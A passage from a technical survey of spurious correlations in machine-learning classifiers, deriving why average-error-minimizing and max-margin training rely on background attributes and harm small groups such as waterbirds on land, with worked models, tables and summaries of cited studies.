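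For small groups, the second term can be much larger than the first. With 56 waterbirds on land and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73·C₂, so the bound allows a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss even if the two groups have identical representations. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, it is 0.15·C₂. The bound also applies to loss, not error, and does not cover gaps between classes. In the Gaussian example with an unrelated attribute, the two groups in the rare class have the same error, so the gap within that class is zero, but the overall gap is 47 points.

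Experiments support the link better than the size of the bound does. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images of colored digits and strengthened the correlation between color and digit class, the alignment loss rose as worst-group accuracy fell. When they trained networks to represent examples with the same label similarly, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*.

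### How the two accuracies move together across models

The bounds cover every possible classifier, but the classifiers that developers train might follow a narrower pattern. Across many models, those with higher accuracy on data like the training data often have higher accuracy on data from a different source too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie close to a straight line when the two accuracies are plotted on probit axes, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. If small groups followed the same pattern, the model with the best average accuracy would usually be a good choice for them too.

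*Accuracy on the Curve* compares accuracy on a majority and a minority subpopulation for 500 models trained on each of six image datasets. On probit axes, the relation was a straight line in the three datasets without a spurious correlation and a curve in the other three, which had one and included a version of Waterbirds. Along part of that curve, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy.

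In a controlled experiment, the researchers varied only how often the attribute and label occurred together. They kept the training set at 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class and a 6,000 to 4,000 split of the attribute. A stronger correlation produced a more pronounced curve. A curve also appeared with three subpopulations of equal size, so imbalance was not necessary to produce one.

These subpopulations differ from the four groups. In Waterbirds, the minority subpopulation is all birds on land, which includes both landbirds, whose background is a helpful cue, and waterbirds, whose background is misleading. Accuracy on just the waterbirds on land could therefore fall more steeply than the curve shows.

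The paper also gives a formula for the difference in accuracy between the two attribute values:

|P(y = +1 | a = +1) − P(y = +1 | a = −1)| × |accuracy on +1 − accuracy on −1|

Suppose that 75% of the examples with one attribute value have the label +1, compared with 12.5% of those with the other. If the classifier is 95% accurate on +1 and 85% accurate on −1, its accuracy on the two subpopulations differs by 0.625 × 10 = 6.25 points. The formula assumes that, within a class, the input contains no information about the attribute, so the two subpopulations differ only in their mixture of labels. It therefore does not apply when a model fails because it relies on a visible background.

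Nonlinear relations also make it harder to estimate accuracy without labels. One method infers it from how often pairs of models agree, but *Accuracy on the Curve* shows that this overestimates accuracy when there is a spurious correlation, probably because the models make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current estimation methods generally fail on datasets where attribute and class are strongly correlated. Five of them worked much better on individual classes of PACS, whose subpopulations have no such correlation, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The comparison is only suggestive, because each of those subpopulations contains a single class.

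Other experiments suggest that a spurious correlation is not always enough to reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When the labels were correct, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on a different test distribution rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the models fitted every corrupted label, one accuracy fell as the other rose. When training stopped before the models fitted every label, the relation was weaker but still positive.

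The results do not necessarily conflict, because the satellite test set pools all its examples, while *Accuracy on the Curve* separates the minority from the majority. Pooling can hide a subset in which the correlation reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Across models, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total).

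The researchers searched for images that would make the correlation negative, so the subset does not show how often such reversals occur in groups chosen beforehand. They did check the result on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images models most often misclassified showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

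Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular test sets show accuracy on the line because they do not change the spurious correlation in a way that would harm the models. Such test sets may still represent the changes a particular developer expects, but they are weak evidence that a better average means a better result for waterbirds on land, where the usual cue points to the wrong label.

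## Why the classifier with the lowest average error may rely on the attribute

In the earlier example with a rare class, the rule with the lowest average error had a high error on that class even with unlimited data. A spurious correlation can cause the same problem for a small group. The rule with the lowest average error may use the attribute because the attribute provides information about the label that the core features lack. The high error on the small group then doesn't come from overfitting (learning the accidents of one training sample) or from the training procedure. Two small models, both with equally common classes, show how this works.

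### Two signals that sometimes disagree

Suppose that a classifier gets two binary signals from each photograph. The core signal comes from the bird and matches the label 85% of the time. The attribute comes from the background, which the classifier can see in the pixels, and matches the label 95% of the time. The signals are independent given the label, so the bird is equally easy to recognize on either background. Multiplying the rates gives the share of photographs in each situation:

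| | Attribute matches label | Attribute conflicts with label |
|---|---|---|
| Core signal right | 80.75% | 4.25% |
| Core signal wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% |

When the signals agree, they are almost always right, so the classifier should follow them. They disagree in 18.5% of the photographs. By Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, the core signal then multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, in favor of one label, and the attribute multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favor of the other. The odds that the attribute is right are about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. The rule with the lowest average error therefore follows the attribute in every photograph, whatever the core signal is.

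| Rule | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the attribute | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Follow the core signal | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

No rule based on these two signals can have a worst-group error below 15%. In a population where the background matches the label only half the time, the background is useless for prediction, so the lowest achievable average error is 15%. A rule's worst-group error is at least as high as its average error in that population, and the worst-group error doesn't change with the group shares.

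The gap between worst-group and average error appears suddenly as the correlation grows. Let p be the share of photographs in which the attribute matches the label. When p is between 50% and 85%, the rule with the lowest average error follows the core signal, and the gap is zero. Above 85%, it follows the attribute instead, with an average error of 1 − p, a worst-group error of 100% and a gap of p. As p rises from 84% to 86%, the rule's average error falls from 15% to 14%, while its worst-group error rises from 15% to 100%.

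Measuring error by class or by background alone again misses the problem, since the attribute rule has an error of 5% on each class and each background. Martinez and colleagues prove that if an example's group can be determined from the input, one classifier can achieve the lowest possible risk in every group at once. This holds for the two backgrounds here, since following the attribute is the best rule for each. It does not hold for the four groups, because they are defined partly by the label, which the classifier has to predict.

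A developer could also compromise by having the classifier follow the attribute in a random fraction r of the disagreements. The average error is then 15 − 10r percent and the worst-group error is 15 + 85r percent, so each point cut from the average error adds 8.5 points to the worst-group error. If worst-group error is capped at 30%, r can be at most about 18%, and the lowest possible average error is about 13.2%. These compromises are a simple case of the fairness-accuracy frontier, which *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) defines as the set of models that are Pareto-efficient in fairness and accuracy.

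### Red and green digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built Colored MNIST, an image dataset with much the same structure. They labeled handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9) and then reversed a random 25% of the labels, so shape alone predicts the label at most 75% of the time. They colored each digit red or green, and the color matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and only 10% of the test set.

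A neural network trained with ERM was 87.4% accurate on the training images and 17.1% accurate on the test images. Since 90% of the test images had a conflicting color, the network was at most 19% accurate on those images (0.171/0.9), an error of at least 81%. A network trained on gray versions of the images was about 73% accurate in both settings.

If the two training sets are the same size, color alone gives the correct label for 85% of the training images, and no rule based on shape and color can do better on new images of the same kind. The network's training accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.4%, which suggests that it followed the color but also memorized some of the reversed labels.

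Minimizing the error on the worse of the two training sets would still have favored a rule that follows the color. That rule has errors of 20% and 10% on the two sets, while a rule that follows the shape has an error of 25% on both. Worst-group training can discourage reliance on color only if the groups separate the matching images from the conflicting ones.

### Two features with Gaussian noise

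The binary model makes every core signal equally reliable, but in real photographs some birds are clear and others are blurred. A second model allows for this variation by making each feature a real number. The core feature x_c has mean y, the spurious feature x_s has mean a, and both have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s. In the group with y = +1 and a = +1, this score has mean w_c + w_s and standard deviation √(w_c² + w_s²). The classifier is wrong when the score is negative. If y = +1 and a = −1, the mean is w_c − w_s instead. Writing Φ(z) again for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, the errors are

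majority error = Φ(−(w_c + w_s) / √(w_c² + w_s²))

minority error = Φ(−(w_c − w_s) / √(w_c² + w_s²))

By symmetry, the same formulas hold for the two groups with y = −1. Only the ratio of the weights matters. With a majority fraction of 95%, the errors are:

| Spurious weight / core weight | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 11.3% | 23.3% | 11.9% |
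| 0.50 | 9.0% | 32.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.76 | 8.1% | 42.3% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |

The lowest average error comes from a ratio of about 0.76. To find it, set the derivative of the average error to zero. If t is the ratio and ρ is the majority fraction, this gives

(1 + t)/(1 − t) = [ρ/(1 − ρ)]·e^(−2t/(1 + t²))

Used alone, the spurious feature has an average error of 19.3%, compared with 15.9% for the core feature. A weaker attribute like this would not affect the best rule in the binary model, but it does in the Gaussian model. There, the core feature is sometimes close to zero and gives little information about the bird, so the background can determine the prediction.

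The reliance does not come from restricting the classifier to a straight boundary. The best rule of any shape adds up the evidence from both features and predicts +1 when

2x_c + log[(0.95e^(x_s) + 0.05e^(−x_s)) / (0.05e^(x_s) + 0.95e^(−x_s))] > 0

Numerical integration gives it an average error of 9.7% and a minority error of 40.5%, only slightly better than the best linear rule. The second term lies between −log 19 and log 19 (about ±2.94) because even a perfectly clear background is only 95% reliable. The background therefore can never outweigh a core feature more than 1.47 from zero.

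Lowering the minority error at first raises the average error less in this model than in the binary one. Reducing the ratio of the weights from 0.76 to 0.50 lowers the minority error by 9.6 points and raises the average error by only 0.4 points. Reducing the ratio all the way to zero lowers the minority error by another 16.8 points but raises the average error by 5.7 points.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* proves that the linear rule with the lowest worst-group error in this model gives the spurious feature no weight. The higher of the two group errors falls as (w_c − |w_s|)/√(w_c² + w_s²) rises. This ratio is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when w_s = 0 and w_c > 0, so the worst-group error is at least Φ(−1), or 15.9%. The same limit holds for nonlinear classifiers, by the argument about a population with 50% agreement.

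The same paper compares this figure with the errors of two specialist classifiers, one for each subpopulation. The minority specialist gives the background a negative weight, so both specialists have an error of only 7.9%. In this Gaussian model, a classifier with separate parts for the two subpopulations cannot remove the difference, although the paper claims that such classifiers do. Choosing the right specialist requires knowing whether the background matches the label. A classifier that receives only the photograph has to infer this from the same two features, so the 15.9% limit still applies.

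The features need not be equally noisy. In their study of overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues replace the denominator with √(w_c²·σ_c² + w_s²·σ_s²), where σ_c and σ_s are the standard deviations of the noise. If σ_c rises to 2, the core feature alone has an error of 30.9% in every group. The spurious feature alone, still with σ_s = 1, then has a lower average error, 19.3%, although its minority error is 84.1%. Poorer photographs of the birds therefore make the background relatively more useful for reducing average error, even if the correlation stays the same.

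### Effect of a larger majority

The best linear rule gives the spurious feature more weight as the majority fraction rises:

| Majority fraction | Spurious weight / core weight | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 75% | 0.28 | 10.9% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| 85% | 0.45 | 9.3% | 31.0% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 0.76 | 8.1% | 42.3% | 9.8% |
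| 99% | 0.95 | 7.9% | 48.5% | 8.3% |

Let R₁(f) be the risk (expected loss) of classifier f when attribute and label agree, and R₂(f) its risk when they conflict. Suppose training selects, from a fixed set, the classifier with the lowest value of ρR₁ + (1 − ρ)R₂, where ρ is the majority fraction. Kim and colleagues prove that, for any such set, the difference R₂ − R₁ for the selected classifier never falls as ρ rises from one half.

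The theorem assumes that the classifier takes a binary spurious feature as input, the classes are balanced in each subpopulation, the risks are finite, and some classifier in the set achieves the minimum. Only the proportions of the subpopulations change, while the distribution of examples within each one stays the same.

The proof compares two majority fractions, ρ and a larger one ρ′, with best classifiers f and f′. Each classifier is at least as good as the other on its own mixture:

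ρR₁(f) + (1 − ρ)R₂(f) ≤ ρR₁(f′) + (1 − ρ)R₂(f′)

ρ′R₁(f′) + (1 − ρ′)R₂(f′) ≤ ρ′R₁(f) + (1 − ρ′)R₂(f)

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

(ρ′ − ρ)·[R₂(f′) − R₁(f′)] ≥ (ρ′ − ρ)·[R₂(f) − R₁(f)]

Since ρ′ − ρ is positive, dividing by it completes the proof. These steps don't require the feature to be binary or the classes to be balanced, so the result also holds for the Gaussian model. Balanced classes are needed only to show that the correlation between attribute and label equals 2ρ − 1.

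The minority risk cannot fall either. If R₂(f′) were lower than R₂(f), then by the inequality, R₁(f′) would also be lower than R₁(f), and f could not have been the best choice for ρ. When the minority has the higher error, the gap between worst-group and average error is ρ·(R₂ − R₁), so it cannot shrink as ρ rises.

The difference can stay constant, as it does in the binary model on either side of p = 85%. The theorem applies only to the loss that training minimizes. If that is the logistic loss, the difference in logistic loss cannot fall, but the theorem does not rule out a fall in the difference in error rates.

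### Spurious and core parts of the error

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, apply similar reasoning to the representations inside a neural network. They define two directions from the average representations of the groups. The core direction Δ_core is the difference between the two classes on the same background, and the spurious direction Δ_spur is the difference between the two backgrounds within a class. If the last layer has weights β, their formula for the worst-group error simplifies to

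worst-group error = Φ((β·Δ_spur − β·Δ_core) / 2s)

where s is the standard deviation of the score within a group. This form applies when β·Δ_spur is positive, as it usually is under ERM with a spurious correlation. The error rises as the weights line up with the spurious direction and falls as they line up with the core direction.

In the Gaussian model, the core direction is (2, 0), the spurious direction is (0, 2), and s is √(w_c² + w_s²). The formula becomes Φ((w_s − w_c)/√(w_c² + w_s²)), which is the minority error derived above.

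Park and colleagues also derive the weights that ERM selects in the extreme case where the minority groups are almost absent from training. They assume that the representations in every group are Gaussian with the same covariance, that both directions are the same across classes and backgrounds, and that each class and each background makes up half the data. If the noise is uncorrelated and of equal size, ERM selects weights proportional to Δ_core + Δ_spur. In the Gaussian model, the weights are then equal and the minority error is 50%, which is the limit that the errors in the table approach as the majority fraction nears 100%. In this extreme case, the minority error would be 91% if the spurious means were ±2 instead of ±1, and 9% if the core means were ±2 and the spurious means were ±1.

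The formula for the error describes any linear last layer that satisfies the Gaussian assumptions, while the formula for the weights depends on the extreme correlation. Real networks need not satisfy either set of assumptions. The success of a training method based on the formula is therefore only indirect evidence for it. Park and colleagues combined a penalty on the spurious part with group DRO, and report these accuracies:

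| | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | New method, average | New method, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 95.1% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

Average accuracy rose on Waterbirds and fell on CelebA. The two models would predict this, since only CelebA's test set keeps the correlation found in training. But the method also changes the class weights in training, which could explain part of the fall on CelebA.

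### When relying on the attribute is a mistake

If the only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible in an unchanging population, relying on the attribute is correct. In the Gaussian model, a classifier that ignored the background would raise the majority error from 8.1% to 15.9% and make about 60% more mistakes overall. Removing a spurious attribute can also raise the error for some groups and lower it for others, for reasons unrelated to group size. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows this for linear regression when the training data leave some weights undetermined.

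Relying on the attribute may stop being the better choice if the group shares change. Kim and colleagues show that, with two subpopulations, a fixed classifier's average error rises by the increase in the minority share times the difference between its errors on the two groups. For the linear rule that is best at a majority fraction of 95%, each percentage point added to the minority share adds about 0.34 percentage points to the average error. The rule remains better than using the core feature alone until the majority fraction falls to about 77%. In the binary model, following the attribute stops being better when the majority fraction falls to 85%. A developer who expects only a small change may therefore reasonably keep a rule that uses the background.

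*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes such a change in its definition of a spurious feature, which must add no information beyond the core feature during deployment. The color in Colored MNIST would not qualify, because it conflicts with the label 90% of the time, and a classifier that accounted for this reversal could use it to predict the label.

No amount of training data from a single unchanging population can show whether the correlation will last. The developer has to learn this from another source, such as a second population or knowledge of how the photographs were taken.

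Relying on the attribute can be objectionable even if the data distribution stays the same after training. Suppose that the label is whether a patient has a disease, the core signal is a scan that is right 85% of the time, and the attribute is which of two equally large clinics the patient attends. At the specialist clinic 95% of patients have the disease, and at the general clinic 5% do. The rule with the lowest average error diagnoses everyone at the specialist clinic and nobody at the general one, whatever the scan shows. It therefore misses every sick patient at the general clinic. Those patients could reasonably complain that the scan would have found 85% of them, and low error for other patients does not resolve that complaint. Using the scan alone would resolve it but triple the total number of wrong diagnoses, and deciding which matters more requires a judgment that cannot be made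 from the data alone.

Developers don't always face this trade-off. Yang and colleagues note that average and worst-group accuracy often rise together across trained models. Better core features can explain this. If the core signal in the binary model were right 96% of the time instead of 85%, the rule with the lowest average error would follow it and err 4% of the time in every group.

If the core signal were always right, using the attribute could not lower the average error. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) argues that this is true of most datasets labeled by people, with exceptions such as blurred objects that labelers identify from the background. If so, the trade-off in these models can explain only part of the gap on ordinary photographs.

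## Why training relies on the attribute even when it is not needed

Networks can rely on the background even in clear photographs, where the bird alone is enough to determine the label. Noisy core features cannot explain this. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause in tasks that they made as easy as possible. Their tasks meet five conditions:

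- The core feature determines the label without error.
- The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing.
- Within each class, the core feature and the spurious feature are independent.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The input lists the two features side by side, so the classifier doesn't have to disentangle them.

### The four-point dataset

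In the simplest such task, the core feature x_c equals the label y. The spurious feature x_s equals B·y in a fraction p of the examples (the majority) and −B·y in the rest. The examples therefore lie on four points, one for each group.

Consider a linear classifier with the score w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm, √(w_c² + w_s²), among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its label. On the four points, this requires

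w_c + B·w_s ≥ 1 for the majority groups

w_c − B·w_s ≥ 1 for the minority groups

Any nonzero w_s lowers one of these scores, and w_c would have to rise above 1 to compensate. The norm is therefore smallest at w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The majority fraction p doesn't appear in the conditions, so the max-margin classifier gives the attribute zero weight even when the attribute matches the label in 99.9% of the examples. A strong correlation alone doesn't explain why training relies on the attribute.

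### Geometric skew

The core feature varies among real examples of a class. As in the earlier example of class imbalance, a larger sample usually includes examples closer to the boundary between the classes, and a classifier needs larger weights to give the nearest examples a score of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the weights grows with the number of examples on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects), but they do not prove that it must.

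The growth matters because the minority groups have fewer examples. Let w_all be the smallest core weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 without using the attribute, and let w_min be the smallest that do so for the minority examples alone. The norm of w_min is usually much smaller than that of w_all, a difference Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew.

For example, suppose that B = 1 and that the core feature is a single number, with the sign of the label and a size of at least 0.2. The large majority groups contain examples with a size of 0.2, but the smallest size among the few minority examples happens to be 1. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. A classifier that also uses the attribute can manage with much smaller weights, w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67:

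- Hardest majority example: 1.67 × 0.2 + 0.67 = 1
- Hardest minority example: 1.67 × 1 − 0.67 = 1

The norm falls from 5 to 1.8, so this is the max-margin classifier. It classifies every training example correctly but misclassifies any new minority example with a core feature smaller than 0.4. The population contains such examples, since the core feature has the same distribution in all groups of a class, but the training set happened to include none.

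For any task that meets the five conditions, with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues bound the spurious weight in terms of the ratio r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

The upper bound holds because a positive w_s lowers every minority score by w_s. The core weights must therefore give each minority example a score of at least 1 + w_s, which requires a norm of at least (1 + w_s)·‖w_min‖. The total norm cannot exceed ‖w_all‖, because a classifier that uses only the core feature can achieve that norm. Hence 1 + w_s ≤ 1/r.

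For the lower bound, consider a classifier with a spurious weight of 1 and core weights of 2·w_min. It gives the minority examples a score of at least 2 − 1 = 1. It also gives the majority examples at least 1, provided that w_min puts none of them on the wrong side. Its norm is √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), and the max-margin classifier's norm can be no larger. But with a spurious weight between 0 and 1, the core weights must still supply at least 1 − w_s for every example, at a norm of at least (1 − w_s)·‖w_all‖. Together these give

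w_s ≥ 1 − 2√(r² + 1/(4‖w_all‖²))

When ‖w_all‖ is large, this is close to 1 − 2r, which is stricter than the simplified bound in the theorem.

At r = 0.04, the theorem implies that w_s is between 0.6 and 24, and the stricter bound raises the lower limit to about 0.92. Even if w_s is only 0.6, reversing the attribute changes a score by 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a majority example with a score of 1. At r = 0.9, the lower bound is negative, so it is uninformative, but the upper bound is 0.11. Reversing the attribute then changes a score by at most 0.22, so every training example would still be classified correctly.

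Nagarajan and colleagues tested this explanation on Binary-MNIST, which has the same two classes as Colored MNIST, low and high digits. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, which made the classes linearly separable, and added one spurious feature. They raised the majority fraction from 50% to 100% and tested the max-margin classifier on digits whose attribute always conflicted with the label. Accuracy fell as the majority fraction rose.

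In a smaller experiment on health records, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. On the original data, the max-margin classifier made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. The researchers then selected a training sample in which this attribute agreed with the label for 581 people and conflicted for 10. The new classifier was 99.5% accurate on test examples where the attribute agreed and 57.2% accurate where it conflicted. The selected sample was about half the size of the original training set, which would not by itself explain why accuracy fell sharply only on the conflicting examples.

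A geometric skew can arise even when the attribute is independent of the label. In a dataset of cats and dogs, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of the training images blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. A neural network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test images were green. Each tinted image was split between the blue and green channels, so subtracting one channel from the other gave a copy of the picture in blue images and a negative of it in green ones. A network that used this difference would do well on blue images and badly on green ones, which may explain the lost accuracy.

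### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, the classifier can rely on the attribute for a long time during training. Gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit of infinite training, and the spurious correlation affects the path it takes.

At the start, all examples have the same loss, and the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times its feature. On the four points with B = 1, this average is 1 for the core feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the spurious feature. At p = 0.95, the spurious weight therefore grows 90% as fast as the core weight.

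Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the path for the exponential loss, e^(−y·f(x)), which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large. Starting from zero with very small steps, the weights at training time t are

w_c = ½·[log(1 + 2pt) + log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_s = ½·[log(1 + 2pt) − log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

These formulas give the following values, with p = 0.6 for comparison:

| Training time t | w_c, p = 0.95 | w_s, p = 0.95 | w_s/w_c, p = 0.95 | w_s/w_c, p = 0.6 |
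|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The spurious weight keeps rising toward ½·log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 at p = 0.95. The classifier relies on it less over time only because the core weight keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic, since the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. At p = 0.95, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls to 0.1 when t is about 5.7 million, and to 0.05 when t is about 14 trillion. For any task that meets the five conditions and has no geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the spurious part of the score, relative to the core part, falls only as 1/log t. Their bounds on this relative size are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p.

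This reliance causes no errors on the four points, because the minority score, w_c − w_s, is positive from the start. It becomes harmful if the core feature is weaker or the spurious feature is stronger than in training. At t = 100, for instance, the classifier would misclassify a minority example whose core feature is 0.3 instead of 1.

To isolate statistical skew in a neural network, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of 30,000 Binary-MNIST images, one with an agreeing attribute and one with a conflicting attribute. Together, these 60,000 images formed a control set with neither skew. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates do not bring any example closer to the boundary, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. The network trained on the larger set still lost more accuracy than the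 one trained on the control set when the attribute changed at test time.

A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 had the same result, except that the control network was not fully robust to changes in the attribute either. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect the control network's incomplete robustness has to do with how neural networks learn representations, which the two skews do not cover.

### Simplicity bias

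Neural networks may also rely on the attribute because it is simpler to detect than the core feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four.

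Researchers trained networks on inputs with one simple feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which determined the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The same happened when the researchers stacked an image of the digit 0 on a car and the digit 1 on a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

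In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy, but those trained with it reached only about 94% to 95%, because they relied on it and ignored the complex features. Lower average error cannot explain this reliance, because using the simple feature raised average error from zero to at least 5%.

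A preference for large margins also cannot explain why the networks used only the simple feature. Using it alone gave a small margin, while using all the features would have put the boundary farther from the training examples. In the geometric account, by contrast, a classifier uses the attribute because doing so enlarges the margin. That account is still needed for linear classifiers, because the core feature and the attribute are equally simple for them.

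*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can also disadvantage a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, if that group is more complex for the model than the others.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the logistic loss, an example that the classifier already gets right with confidence contributes little to the gradient. Once the classifier can use the attribute to classify the majority examples confidently, those examples contribute little to learning the core feature.

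Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate the size of this slowdown. Suppose that a network has learned the best possible prediction from the attribute alone, which gives its label a probability of p. Each majority example then contributes to the gradient with weight 1 − p, and each minority example with weight p. Averaged over the training set, the weight is

p·(1 − p) + (1 − p)·p = 2p(1 − p)

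With the correlation, the gradient for the core feature falls to 4p(1 − p) of the size it would have without one, which is 75% at p = 0.75, 19% at p = 0.95 and 4% at p = 0.99.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. It proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a binary task with two overlapping features. The proof uses a linear approximation of a very wide network, called the neural tangent kernel regime.

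If large scores cause the starvation, penalizing them should help the network learn the core feature without any change to the data. *Gradient Starvation* tests this with spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the squared scores to the loss. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This improvement is weaker evidence for the mechanism than its size suggests, because the experiment used a variant of the penalty with separate settings for blond and non-blond faces, which could also have corrected the class imbalance.

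On Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and green digits, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Because the labels are noisy, color is useful to ERM, so this result is weak evidence about tasks where the core feature is sufficient. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty using the test data. In a more informative test, they removed the digits and left only the color. The networks trained with and without the penalty were both 9.4% accurate, so both had learned to use color. The network trained without the penalty was far more confident in its answers, which allowed color to outweigh shape when both were present.

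### The order in which networks learn features

Qiu and colleagues examined how simplicity and correlation together determine when a network learns each feature. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of one set of entries, and the spurious feature was the product of a smaller set, so it was easier to learn. They kept drawing new examples during training, so the network could not succeed by memorizing a fixed sample.

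At the start of training, a feature's gradient is much smaller when its product has more entries. If both products had the same number of entries, the paper's formulas would make the spurious feature's gradient 2p − 1 times the core feature's, the same factor as on the four points. The spurious feature therefore starts with the larger gradient only if its product has fewer entries and the correlation is strong enough.

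A simpler attribute or a stronger correlation delayed learning of the core feature. The delay increased abruptly past a certain correlation strength, but even at p = 0.99 the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. The networks of Shah and colleagues never learned their complex features, possibly because they trained on a fixed sample and could memorize the examples that the simple feature got wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse performance when the dataset was limited.

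The network usually kept the spurious feature after learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the core feature adds γ_c to every example's score, while the spurious feature adds γ_s for majority examples and subtracts it for minority examples. At p = 0.95, the value of γ_s that minimizes the loss is 2.94 when γ_c is zero. They write that this value falls to zero as γ_c grows without limit. Their formula for the loss instead gives a limit of ½·log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47, the same as for the spurious weight on the four points, although the spurious feature's share of the total score does fall to zero.

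Most units in these networks specialized in either the core feature or the spurious one. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy, mainly by reducing the weights on the units that detected the spurious feature. This can work only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. It therefore helps to distinguish a network that has not learned the core feature from one that has learned it but gives too much weight to the spurious one.

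Two later papers prove parts of this account. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes all of training for a two-layer network and shows that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. The spurious feature in this model is linear, and the core feature depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network in the neural tangent kernel regime learns the spurious feature faster early in training if that feature is frequent and stronger than the core feature.

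However, a network does not always learn the two features in separate phases. When Qiu and colleagues used features that a network can learn in small steps, the network learned both at the same time. Methods that identify minority examples from an early model's mistakes, such as *Just Train Twice*, then worked poorly, because those mistakes no longer distinguished minority examples from the rest.

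### Changing the loss to separate the explanations

The slow correction in statistical skew depends on the loss. Under the squared loss, ½(y·f(x) − 1)², gradient descent on the four points gives

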